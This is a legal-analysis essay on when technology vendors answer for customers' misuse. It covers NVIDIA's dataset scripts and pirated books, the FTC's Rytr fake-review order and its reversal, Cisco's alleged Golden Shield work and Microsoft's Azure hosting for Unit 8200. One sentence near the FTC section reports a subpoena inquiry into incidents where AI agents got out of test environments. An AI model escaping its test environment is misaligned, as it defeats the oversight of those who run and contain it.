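The tailoring test in *Cox* does not include a rule for deciding where a service begins and ends. Cox sold an internet connection, which had no obvious parts to separate. The NeMo Megatron Framework has many parts, and the result of the test depends on which one a court considers.

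| What the court examines | Uses other than copying The Pile | Tailored to infringement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole framework | Training on lawful text, speech recognition, molecular analysis | No |
| The preprocessing module | Preparing any text, including the customer's own | No |
| The script for The Pile | None on the authors' account; any other dataset on NVIDIA's | Depends on the code, and on whether copying The Pile is ever lawful |
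| The configuration line | None, but the line does nothing without the script | The test gives no useful answer |

NVIDIA easily wins the first row. It would win even if most of its customers trained on pirated books, because the test in *Sony* and *Cox* is what a product is capable of.

NVIDIA should win the second row too. The module that decompresses text and turns it into numbers isn't tied to any particular dataset. A hospital could run it on its own medical records, and a newspaper could run it on its archive. The downloaded books would be of little use for training without it, but under *Cox*, a general tool isn't unlawful just because infringers find it useful.

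Tigar put the question at the level of the third row. If the script can fetch only The Pile, and fetching The Pile is always infringement, the script has no lawful use. NVIDIA's best reply is that a customer could make the same code fetch something else by changing an address. The plaintiffs would answer that a court should judge the script as NVIDIA shipped it. Neither answer is complete. Nearly any program can be rewritten for an innocent purpose, so that possibility alone can't save a tool. But a setting that the vendor documents and expects customers to change is an ordinary feature, and what the script does with other values ought to count among its uses.

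The test stops working at the fourth level, a single line containing The Pile's web address. The line only points to The Pile, so a court that considered it alone could call it tailored to infringement, but the same would be true of a link in a research paper. It makes more sense to say that the line is not a service or a product, and to ask why the vendor included it, which is a question about inducement.

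Patent law has dealt with a similar problem, and it is relevant here because Justice Thomas matched the tailoring test to the patent statute. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases reasoned that a manufacturer should not escape liability by building an infringing component into a larger product with other, separable features. A year later, in *Lucent v. Gateway*, Microsoft wanted the court to consider Outlook as a whole, but the court looked at the small calendar tool for picking dates, because putting it inside a larger program did not change what it did.

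These rulings do not bind a judge in a copyright case, but they support Tigar's choice. They also suggest how far to divide a product. A component counts separately if it does something recognisable by itself and the vendor could have left it out without breaking the rest. The script for The Pile seems to meet that description, since NVIDIA calls it optional. NVIDIA's point is that nobody had to use the script, but being optional also makes it easier to examine separately.

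The plaintiffs' strongest argument for dividing the framework is that a vendor could otherwise escape liability for any tool by bundling it with others. It could put a program for stealing films into an office suite and defend the suite by citing the spreadsheet's lawful uses. NVIDIA warns that dividing products this way could make the makers of cloud platforms, compilers and data tools liable for what their customers do. That is a fair objection to a rule that lets plaintiffs divide software as finely as they like, but any part of a compiler that is useful on its own is still a general tool.

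Vendors may find it easy to avoid liability under Tigar's approach. Hugging Face's general loading function fetches whatever dataset the user names, so it has many lawful uses, while the NVIDIA script allegedly has none because it names the dataset in advance. A vendor could turn such a script into a general loader by deleting the dataset's address and letting customers type it in. It would face an inducement claim if it then printed the address in its tutorial. Otherwise it would probably not be liable, even though customers could still find The Pile with a search engine. The ruling therefore makes vendors more careful about which datasets they name but leaves them free to build fast downloaders.

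### A script for a dataset that is mostly lawful

Books3 makes up about one-eighth of The Pile. Some of the rest is plainly lawful to copy, such as US court opinions and books whose copyright has expired. Much of it is less certain, because web pages and film subtitles are usually under copyright too. If we assume in NVIDIA's favour that everything outside Books3 is lawful to copy, the script might seem to have a substantial lawful use.

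A customer cannot use the script to get the lawful part of The Pile without also copying the unlawful part. A Betamax owner could tape a baseball game without taping a film, but a customer who runs the script gets the court opinions and the novels together. Since the test in *Cox* concerns uses, the natural thing to count is runs of the script, and every run copies the books. Fetching a single file would not help, because every file holds thousands of books.

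If NVIDIA did train Megatron 345M on The Pile without Books3, as it claims in its defence, the dataset has a valuable use that doesn't involve the books. A customer using the script could also exclude the books, but only after downloading them, so the lawful use would begin with an infringing copy unless the law excuses that copy for some other reason.

The tailoring claim would fail if EleutherAI had kept the 22 parts in separate files and the script had let customers choose among them, because a customer could then fetch only the patents. The authors could still argue inducement if the script fetched Books3 by default.

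Counting runs would condemn tools that nobody thinks of as piracy tools, though. Almost every large collection of web text includes something its owner never agreed to share, so if one unlicensed novel among a million documents makes every run of a download script unlawful, nearly every script for a large dataset is tailored to infringement. A court would probably avoid that result by asking what people want the dataset for. The proportion of infringing material would then matter again, and so would its role in the dataset. Books3 contained about 197,000 whole books, from a source named in The Pile's own documentation, and long books are valued as training text. It was much more than a stray novel, but only an eighth of the collection. The law has not yet settled how large the lawful share must be.

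A ruling on fair use could make the proportion irrelevant. If a customer's copying of books for training is fair use, the whole run is lawful and the script has a lawful use. Judge Vince Chhabria has ruled that Meta's training of AI on books was fair use, although the authors' claims over its use of BitTorrent, a system for sharing files among many users, continued after that ruling. Other judges need not follow him, and a court may treat downloading a pirated copy differently from training on it.

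### What has happened since

The authors will eventually need to show that at least one customer used a script to copy their books, because contributory infringement requires somebody to have infringed directly. The scripts ran on customers' machines, so NVIDIA may have little evidence of this, and the customers' records would be a better source.

On 23 November 2026 Tigar let the authors amend their complaint again, and they filed the new version the next day. It adds allegations of more direct help. Van der Sar, in *NVIDIA Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege*, reports the authors' claim that NVIDIA shared pirated books with the software company Adobe during a project to extract text from 250 million pages, some of which came from pirate libraries. In return, they say, Adobe agreed to use NVIDIA's language models in some of its products. They also allege that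 NVIDIA shared training data with the AI companies Cohere and Imbue.

If the authors can prove this, they will not need to argue about how much of the framework to examine, because NVIDIA would have handed over the books themselves. But so far they allege only on "information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that their own books were among those NVIDIA shared. The new complaint also accuses NVIDIA of uploading pieces of pirated books to strangers while downloading the books through BitTorrent. NVIDIA's response is due in December.

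The parties are also fighting over evidence of NVIDIA's own downloads after 1 July 2024, the agreed discovery cutoff. A magistrate judge enforced the cutoff, and the authors have challenged the order. According to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026), NVIDIA disclosed another later download on 30 September. NVIDIA says this download would not increase the damages because the Copyright Act allows one statutory award per work, however many times someone copies it. If that is right, the script claim may add little money for authors who win on NVIDIA's own copying. It would matter more if NVIDIA's copying was fair use and a customer's was not.

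Two other suits are similar to the script claim but don't involve the same question. In October 2023, a group of writers including Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued EleutherAI and companies that had trained on Books3, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of links to images on the web. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. The case concerned a copy LAION had made while checking its list, so the court did not have to decide whether LAION is responsible when other people follow the links. A ruling on that question would have been useful here, because a list of links is similar to the configuration line in NVIDIA's settings file.

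Fact discovery in *Nazemian* closes on 12 February 2027. Under Tigar's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the authors must ask by 11 March to represent a class of other copyright owners, and the hearing is on 26 August 2027. Tigar will set dates for summary judgment and trial only after he rules on that request.

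## Rytr and the US rule against supplying the means to deceive

Copyright law does little to stop fake reviews because their text is usually original. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against them under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it charged Rytr, whose AI writing service could draft product reviews. It did not allege that Rytr had posted any reviews itself. The FTC obtained a 20-year ban that December and cancelled it a year later.

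### What the FTC alleged

Rytr sold 43 writing templates for text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of them was "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "urgent", typed a title or a few keywords, and received up to three drafts to copy. Unlimited output cost $29 a month, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr.

The FTC objected that the drafts contained details the user had never supplied. Someone who typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a first-person account of a dog that now shed less and had a shinier coat. A request about a roof inspection produced a review whose narrator was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would almost certainly be making false claims.

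The FTC counted 630 subscribers in Rytr's records who had each used the feature to generate more than 100 reviews, including 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone.

The FTC accused Rytr both of supplying customers with the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

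Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC approved its *Decision and Order* by 3 votes to 2 on 16 December 2024. The order barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised as doing so. Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant, even though customers could ask it for a review.

### Means and instrumentalities

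Lawyers call the theory behind the first charge "means and instrumentalities". Under this theory, a company violates Section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive consumers, even if it never deals with consumers itself. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) traces the theory to *Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shopkeepers who bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had equipped the shops to defraud their customers.

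Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted against the Rytr case, now chairs the FTC. Under him, the FTC ended the Rytr ban with its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which lists three situations in which the theory may apply. One is supplying deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses on consumers. In *Regina* (1963), for example, a supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers.

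Another way to violate the rule is to supply an inherently deceptive product or service. The FTC cites *Gellman* (1961), one of many cases against makers of punch boards and push cards, which retailers used to run illegal lotteries. Ferguson also includes products whose only purpose is to help someone violate Section 5.

The last situation can cover a product with many honest uses. The supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The FTC gives a case about clocks as its example.

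In 1957 a new company acquired the name and trademarks of the Waltham Watch Company, an old Massachusetts manufacturer. The new company made no watches or clocks but licensed the name to David Singer, who sold imported German clocks. Singer recruited distributors with advertisements about a "famous 150-year-old company" that had nothing to do with his clocks. Under a later version of the licence, he owed Waltham fifty cents a clock and at least $50,000 a year.

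Waltham argued that its contractual right to approve all of Singer's advertising protected it. But its officers had received many complaints, and Singer's wife testified that the couple treated silence from Waltham as approval. Judge Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, wrote that the company "could not sit back and ignore the complaints". Waltham cancelled the licence more than two months after the FTC filed its case, which the court considered too late.

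An AI vendor's usage policy resembles Waltham's approval clause. It lets the vendor stop a customer, but on this reasoning it would not protect a vendor that ignored complaints.

The case gives less support for liability based on reason to know, because Waltham's officers actually knew. For that part of the test, Ferguson relied on an FTC statement in the *Shell Oil* case of 1999, which concerned companies that originate a false claim themselves. He also cited a 2024 FTC proposal on impersonation scams. The FTC had first proposed to hold liable anyone who supplied the means of impersonation, whatever they knew. After commenters objected that this would catch unwitting suppliers, the FTC proposed to cover only those who knew or had reason to know. About six months later, it charged Rytr without alleging any knowledge.

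### The reversal of December 2025

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside in a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's consent. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, had directed the FTC to review its past orders and change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, this was the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

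The commissioners found that the allegations fitted none of the three situations. They pointed out that the FTC had accused Rytr only of selling a tool that customers might use to write deceptive marketing material, not of writing any itself. They held that the feature was not inherently deceptive because an honest customer could use it for a first draft. They accepted that the volume of reviews came closest to showing knowledge, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

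The reasoning on marketing material is open to challenge. Rytr's model invented the roofer, just as Winsted chose the word "wool", and both companies' buyers could tell that the statement was false. But Winsted's label was already on the clothes, whereas a Rytr customer could edit or discard a draft. Holyoak (2024) stressed this difference in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, adding that users chose the tone and decided whether to post. Her argument is good for customers who edit their drafts, but poor for those who copy them by the thousand.

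The commissioners also wrote that the original complaint had acknowledged honest uses for the tool, including as an editable first draft. But in the paragraph they cite, the FTC alleged only that the service produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. The idea of an editable first draft came from the dissents. Some people would plausibly use the feature that way, but the 2024 majority had not conceded it.

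The commissioners' argument about innovation depends on their legal conclusion that the ban corrected no violation, which made its burden on a young industry undue. They did not explain how they would weigh innovation against a ban that did correct a violation. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC has reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify them. The executive branch's AI policy explains why the FTC reopened the Rytr order, but most of the legal reasons appear in the 2024 dissents, written before Trump returned to office.

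### Which disagreements were about law

Ferguson accused the 2024 majority of making any product illegal if someone might use it to deceive. By that logic, he wrote, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards. The *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) from the SIIA, a trade association for software companies, raised a similar objection about tools with many uses.

The majority denied holding that view. In letters to its critics, the FTC (2024) wrote that it had not concluded that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law. It emphasised that Rytr's feature needed minimal input and could produce unlimited reviews, and cited the heavy users. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the feature really had no more than trivial legitimate uses, so on that point the two sides disagreed mainly about facts.

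The FTC had little evidence about ordinary users and did not report how many subscribers had drafted one or two reviews, or how many edited the drafts. Holyoak imagined a dog owner who reads a draft praising reduced shedding, remembers that the dog has been shedding more, and corrects the review. If even a modest share of subscribers worked that way, the FTC was wrong to claim that the feature had no real legitimate use. The FTC examined one template among 43, a narrower focus than NVIDIA wanted in the authors' suit, but that doesn't help the FTC's case when the template itself has an honest use.

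Both dissenters emphasised that the FTC had not identified a single posted review that Rytr had generated. Ferguson accepted that the FTC need not prove that a deceptive statement fooled anyone, and the unfairness test covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury. Consumer Reports (2024), which supported the order, cited evidence of how heavily shoppers rely on reviews. So the FTC did not strictly need a published example, but without one it had to ask people to infer what subscribers did with the drafts. It might have found examples by searching review sites for text from the drafts, if Rytr had kept them.

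The dissenters had the stronger argument on the legal question of whether the supplier must know of the deception. The majority could have cited a sentence in *Waltham* that condemns putting the means to mislead into others' hands and doesn't mention knowledge, but the court wrote it about a company whose officers knew. Ferguson was less careful about how much knowledge to require. He first accepted "reason to know", then concluded that the government must show a defendant "knew" it was participating in the wrong. The FTC's 2025 order kept the "reason to know" standard, which makes a vendor's records more important.

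The dissenters also raised two objections that don't depend on the missing evidence. They said the ban was too broad, and Ferguson argued that the theory threatened free speech because it could apply to Microsoft Word.

### What a vendor's records could show

The FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked into the accounts that used the service heavily. Whether the records gave Rytr reason to know of deception depends on the account.

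| What the records show | Why it is suspicious | A possible innocent explanation | What would make the case much stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39,200 reviews of "replica" handbags and watches in a month | Nobody buys, tries and reviews over 1,200 products a day | Someone is testing the software or collecting examples of fake reviews | Matching text on shopping sites |
| Thousands of reviews of a business by a user whose email address matches its name | A business is not its own customer | Staff are writing samples for a training course | A warning from a review site |
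| Hundreds of reviews of garage door firms in 13 cities | The user is probably writing for paying clients | An agency is drafting text for real customers to correct | A support request about posting from several accounts |
| Just over 100 reviews over several years | Very little | The user reviews a lot of purchases | Evidence specific to that user |

The replica account is the hardest to explain as honest use. Even if the records counted all three drafts from each request, the subscriber was making more than 400 requests a day. No one could have edited that many drafts to match real purchases.

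The account with the matching email address is suspicious for a different reason. If a business posts a draft praising itself as a customer review, the review is false however plausible the wording, and Rytr had both the business's name and the user's email address. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several high-volume accounts, apparently including a business, "seem likely to have been fake if used".

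Rytr's customers copied the text by hand and posted it elsewhere, so Rytr had records of the drafts but not of whether they were published. A vendor whose agents also post the reviews would have records of publication, and would find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to know of any deception.

Complaints would also give a vendor the missing knowledge, as they did in *Waltham*. In the kettle example, a vendor that kept serving the customer after the shopping site's letter would closely fit the knowledge situation, especially if its own records showed that the account had generated the same text. A subscription vendor supplies the tool again every month, so what it learns in March can make it liable for what it supplies in April.

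It is less clear whether unusual volume gives a vendor reason to know if nobody there has examined it. In its 2025 order, the FTC did not rule this out, because it faulted its earlier complaint for alleging no connection between the volume and any deception. Passing 100 reviews would not be enough on its own, but the replica account probably did give Rytr reason to know, because the number of reviews, the products and the lack of any plausible honest purpose all suggest deception.

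A strong case about the replica account would have supported an order requiring Rytr to investigate and cut off such accounts, but not one taking the feature away from everyone. Three consumer and privacy groups proposed a similar remedy, asking the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts plainly meant for generating reviews in bulk. The FTC replied that the ban was already broad enough. The groups' proposed limit would have fitted the evidence better and left the dog owner with a drafting tool.

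### Uses of the theory since Rytr

The FTC used the theory again in May 2026, apparently for the first time since the reversal, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). The defendants, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were two small marketing firms that had supplied a larger one, Cox Media Group, with an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup.

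The FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift accuses it of giving Cox Media sales language such as "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghost-writing answers to sceptical customers. This is a deceptive-marketing case, like *Regina*. The firms were liable for false statements they had written, and the FTC did not have to show what a customer did with a working tool. The three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC finalized the settlement in August, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

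The FTC has since turned to the largest AI developers, but over a different problem. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported its demands for information in October 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the investigation covers companies' controls on their own agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of test environments. Zweifel-Keegan also reports that Ferguson said at a Reuters event in September that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson was talking about companies' responsibility for their agents, but the same logs could show what a vendor had reason to know about its customers.

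States can take a different view under their own consumer-protection laws, and Hogan Lovells expected that more enforcement might move to the states after the reversal. It is unclear whether any state has tried the theory against an AI vendor.

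## Surveillance built on vendor technology: Cisco in China and Microsoft in Israel

The FTC can act against a vendor without finding a victim, but people harmed by a vendor's customer usually have to sue for themselves. Outside copyright, their main legal theory is aiding and abetting, which is broader than the test that *Cox* left for copyright. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued the network-equipment maker Cisco on this theory over a surveillance system in China. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended their claims without deciding whether Cisco had helped their persecutors.

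### What counts as knowing and substantial help

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue those who aid and abet it. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), according to the official summary on Justia.

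Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court case. The defendant kept the books for her partner's burglaries, and the court held her liable for a killing he committed during one of them. *Halberstam* requires that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that she knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, courts look at the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, her relationship to the wrongdoer, and her state of mind. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for modest help, and extensive help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge.

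The family met the first two requirements, since the companies knew that ISIS was using their platforms, but not the third. ISIS had the same accounts as everybody else, and the recommendation software matched its videos to likely viewers just as it matched cooking videos. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or received any special treatment. They mainly complained that the companies had removed too little, and they could point to no legal duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. Justice Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that the weaker the link between the defendant and the wrong, the more proof of intentional help a court should demand.

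One allegation came closer to individual dealings with a bad customer. The family alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a scheme that shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The claim failed because the family gave no details of the sums, the number of accounts or the content of the videos. A similar claim with better evidence could succeed against a vendor that approves customers one at a time.

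Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to physical goods. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided dealers who sold guns to drug traffickers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the companies had taken part in unlawful sales. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion at length. She had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But Mexico had named no such dealer and no particular sale, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers.

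Kagan went further and thought it "far from clear" that knowingly supplying a rogue dealer on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting. She also gave little weight to the guns' design, because rifles with Spanish-language names may appeal to traffickers but also appeal to many lawful buyers.

Her example of a supplier that did cross the line was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor in a case the Court decided in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the normal amount. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Morphine was an ordinary product, and the pharmacy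 was guilty because of how it had dealt with one buyer.

An AI company that sells the same model to everybody, knowing some buyers will abuse it, looks much more like Twitter than like Direct Sales. Its position gets worse if its sales staff notice that one account is generating millions of intimidating messages and offer that account a volume discount.

### The allegations about the Golden Shield

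The plaintiffs who sued Cisco alleged that it did far more than supply a standard product. Cisco has long denied customising its equipment for repression, and no court has tested the allegations because the judge dismissed the suit before the exchange of evidence. Justice Sotomayor sets out the allegations, taking them as true, in her dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

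In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party declared Falun Gong organisations illegal and began a campaign of arrests, forced labour and torture. It wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, to find practitioners through their internet use. Chinese engineers could not yet build one, so the party invited American technology companies to submit proposals.

Cisco allegedly campaigned hard for the work. Its chief executive met China's president and other officials, and its internal files contained a pledge to meet the programme's anti-Falun Gong aims and references to practitioners as "viruses". Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows presented its products as useful for *douzheng*, or violent political struggle, against Falun Gong.

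The party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts. According to the plaintiffs, engineers working in the United States then built software that analysed patterns of Falun Gong activity online, identified individual users and tracked their traffic in real time. Cisco's staff in San Jose, California, kept supporting and expanding the system. They later added video surveillance, which, together with facial recognition, became a main way of identifying practitioners at protests and religious gatherings. Officials allegedly used information from the system, including details about practitioners' families, to pressure detainees into renouncing their beliefs.

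Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, stresses that Commerce Department rules permitted the company to sell networking hardware and software to Chinese police. This is a fair answer to the charge that the sales were illegal exports. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about software written to recognise members of one religion, because permission to ship equipment doesn't establish what the seller knew and intended when it adapted the equipment.

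### What the courts decided

The plaintiffs sued in 2011, most of them under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". One plaintiff, a US citizen, sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual liable for damages if he "subjects" someone to torture. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2014.

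In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the lawsuit. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, the court held that a plaintiff could sue for aiding and abetting under both statutes, and that these plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco knowingly participated from within the United States. The location mattered because the Supreme Court had earlier held that the Alien Tort Statute does not cover conduct abroad. Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part, pointing out that to hold Cisco liable, an American court would first have to find that the Chinese Communist Party and the Ministry of Public Security had broken international law, and that such a finding could damage relations between the United States and China.

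The Supreme Court reversed on 23 June 2026. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026) gives the votes as 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8–1 on the torture statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for the majority, made two rulings:

- **The Alien Tort Statute:** courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. Since there is no right to sue the torturer under this statute, there is none to sue a company for helping him.
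- **The torture statute:** the right to sue in the Torture Victim Protection Act covers those who subject a person to torture, and not those who aid and abet them.

In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had called the 1789 law purely jurisdictional, meaning it gave courts power to hear cases but gave no one a right to sue. It had still allowed judges to recognise a few new claims, with great caution. In the first ruling, Barrett wrote that judges had never really had that authority. She reasoned that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and that every such suit risks interfering in foreign policy.

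Neither ruling concerns the facts. The majority did not hold that Cisco's alleged conduct was acceptable or that it fell short of knowing and substantial assistance, and it never applied the *Taamneh* test to Cisco. Before the justices, Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids the abuses the plaintiffs described, or that it recognises liability for aiding and abetting them. Barrett acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and suggested that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress.

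So foreign victims could not sue another vendor under these two statutes for building the same system, however strong the evidence. They might still try ordinary tort claims under state law, or a foreign court. Three weeks after the decision, the military contractor CACI (2026) relied on it when asking a federal appeals court to throw out a judgment over the abuse of detainees in Iraq.

### The dissent

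Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. The majority left in place *Sosa*'s assumption that people can sue over three offences familiar in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct. She saw no reason to allow those claims but not claims over torture or genocide, which international law now condemns at least as firmly.

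Barrett's answer was that eighteenth-century lawyers thought judges discovered such offences in existing law, whereas judges today know they would be creating them. This explains the three exceptions, but some evidence doesn't fit it easily. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, wrote that foreigners could sue under the statute after Americans entered Spanish Florida and French Haiti and abducted slaves, which had nothing to do with piracy, ambassadors or safe conduct.

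The dissenters also had good reason to ask why the Court needed a rule for every case. Christen had found reasons to stop this one suit, and the majority could have adopted them. Sotomayor doubted even those reasons, since Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong. The number of suits also looks small compared with the flood of litigation that Cisco feared. According to a study Sotomayor cited, plaintiffs had filed about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, and 52 had succeeded. Barrett replied that many others had ended in large settlements, so the statute put more pressure on companies than the count of judgments suggests.

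Sotomayor dissented alone on the torture statute. Kagan and Jackson agreed with the majority that "subjects" does not cover people who merely assist, but they rejected the majority's suggestion that Congress must use the words "aid and abet".

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unlike Cisco, Microsoft was renting out computers it still controlled. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Their sources described a system in use since 2022 that took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Some said officers had used the recordings when preparing air strikes. The reporters also wrote that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on a segregated, more secure area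 within Azure.

Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry before. In May 2025 it announced that, after interviewing employees and examining documents, it had found no evidence that the ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

After the August report, Microsoft said that its standard terms forbade storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it commissioned a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling. Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, the reviewers did not open the ministry's files and could not listen to recordings or count calls. They worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial accounts, internal documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry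 was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, and that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Other work continued, including cybersecurity. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

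The withdrawal may have had little effect on the unit. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The dispute continued in December 2025, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data-protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of the data.

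The case shows that a hosting company can act against misuse, but it is less encouraging about whether the company will notice. Microsoft had the contractual right and the technical means to stop, and it did so without a court order. But its first review had found nothing, and information from journalists prompted the second. A hosting company can see from consumption figures that a customer is storing an enormous amount of audio, but not whose voices are in it.

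### What customisation and continuing service add

The guns and social media accounts in the Court's two cases were the same for every user. A supplier that customises its product has a weaker defence that it treated the wrongdoer like everyone else. Customisation can also be good evidence of knowledge, since an engineer can't write software that recognises Falun Gong users without being told whom to look for. It also means the supplier helped more. If Chinese engineers really could not build the Golden Shield, Cisco supplied something the party lacked, whereas ISIS could have posted its videos almost anywhere.

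A vendor's responsibility depends heavily on what it customises the product to do, since vendors routinely adapt software for customers such as hospitals and banks. The secure area that Microsoft's engineers reportedly helped to build would protect tax records as well as intercepted calls, so the work alone is weak evidence of what Microsoft knew about the contents. Cisco allegedly built software whose function was to identify members of a persecuted group. An AI company that helps a police force run a language model securely is closer to Microsoft's case, while one that tunes a classifier on the posts of a religious minority to find more of its members is closer to Cisco's.

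A vendor that provides a continuing service can reconsider whether to serve the customer as it gets better information. *Taamneh* limits how much this matters in law, because without a duty to cut a customer off, leaving the service on is only a failure to act. Renewing a contract, expanding capacity or sending engineers to improve the system is an act. The plaintiffs accused Cisco of providing upgrades for years, and Direct Sales kept promoting morphine after the warnings.

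If Microsoft had left everything running after its review, a US plaintiff would have needed a law that allowed the claim, and even then would probably have struggled to show aiding and abetting from that alone. Microsoft's moral position would have been much worse, because it would have known roughly what the customer was doing, had a rule against it, and been able to stop without losing much.

### Whether the customer's free choice breaks the chain

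Vendors accused of enabling abuse often answer that somebody else chose to commit it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made a similar argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that when a person freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits what someone else has done, we usually trace the harm to that person and no further back. Cisco did not arrest anyone, and it did not control Chinese officials.

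The wrongdoer's free choice is not a complete defence for the helper, because aiding and abetting always involves a second person who chose freely. The doctor who bought morphine from Direct Sales decided for himself what to do with it, and Halberstam's killer decided to kill. A burglar's free will doesn't excuse the lookout. Helping someone commit a wrong is a different kind of fault from causing it, and the free choice shows only that the helper didn't cause the wrong in the way the wrongdoer did.

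The argument is relevant when a law refers to causing harm. Barrett read "subjects" in the torture statute as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, and thought that an aider could be too many steps removed. Sotomayor, unlike her colleagues, found it natural to say that a company subjects victims to torture if it equips a torture chamber with all the necessary tools. Even the majority accepted that somebody who orders torture can be liable under the statute, although the torturer who obeys the order also makes a choice.

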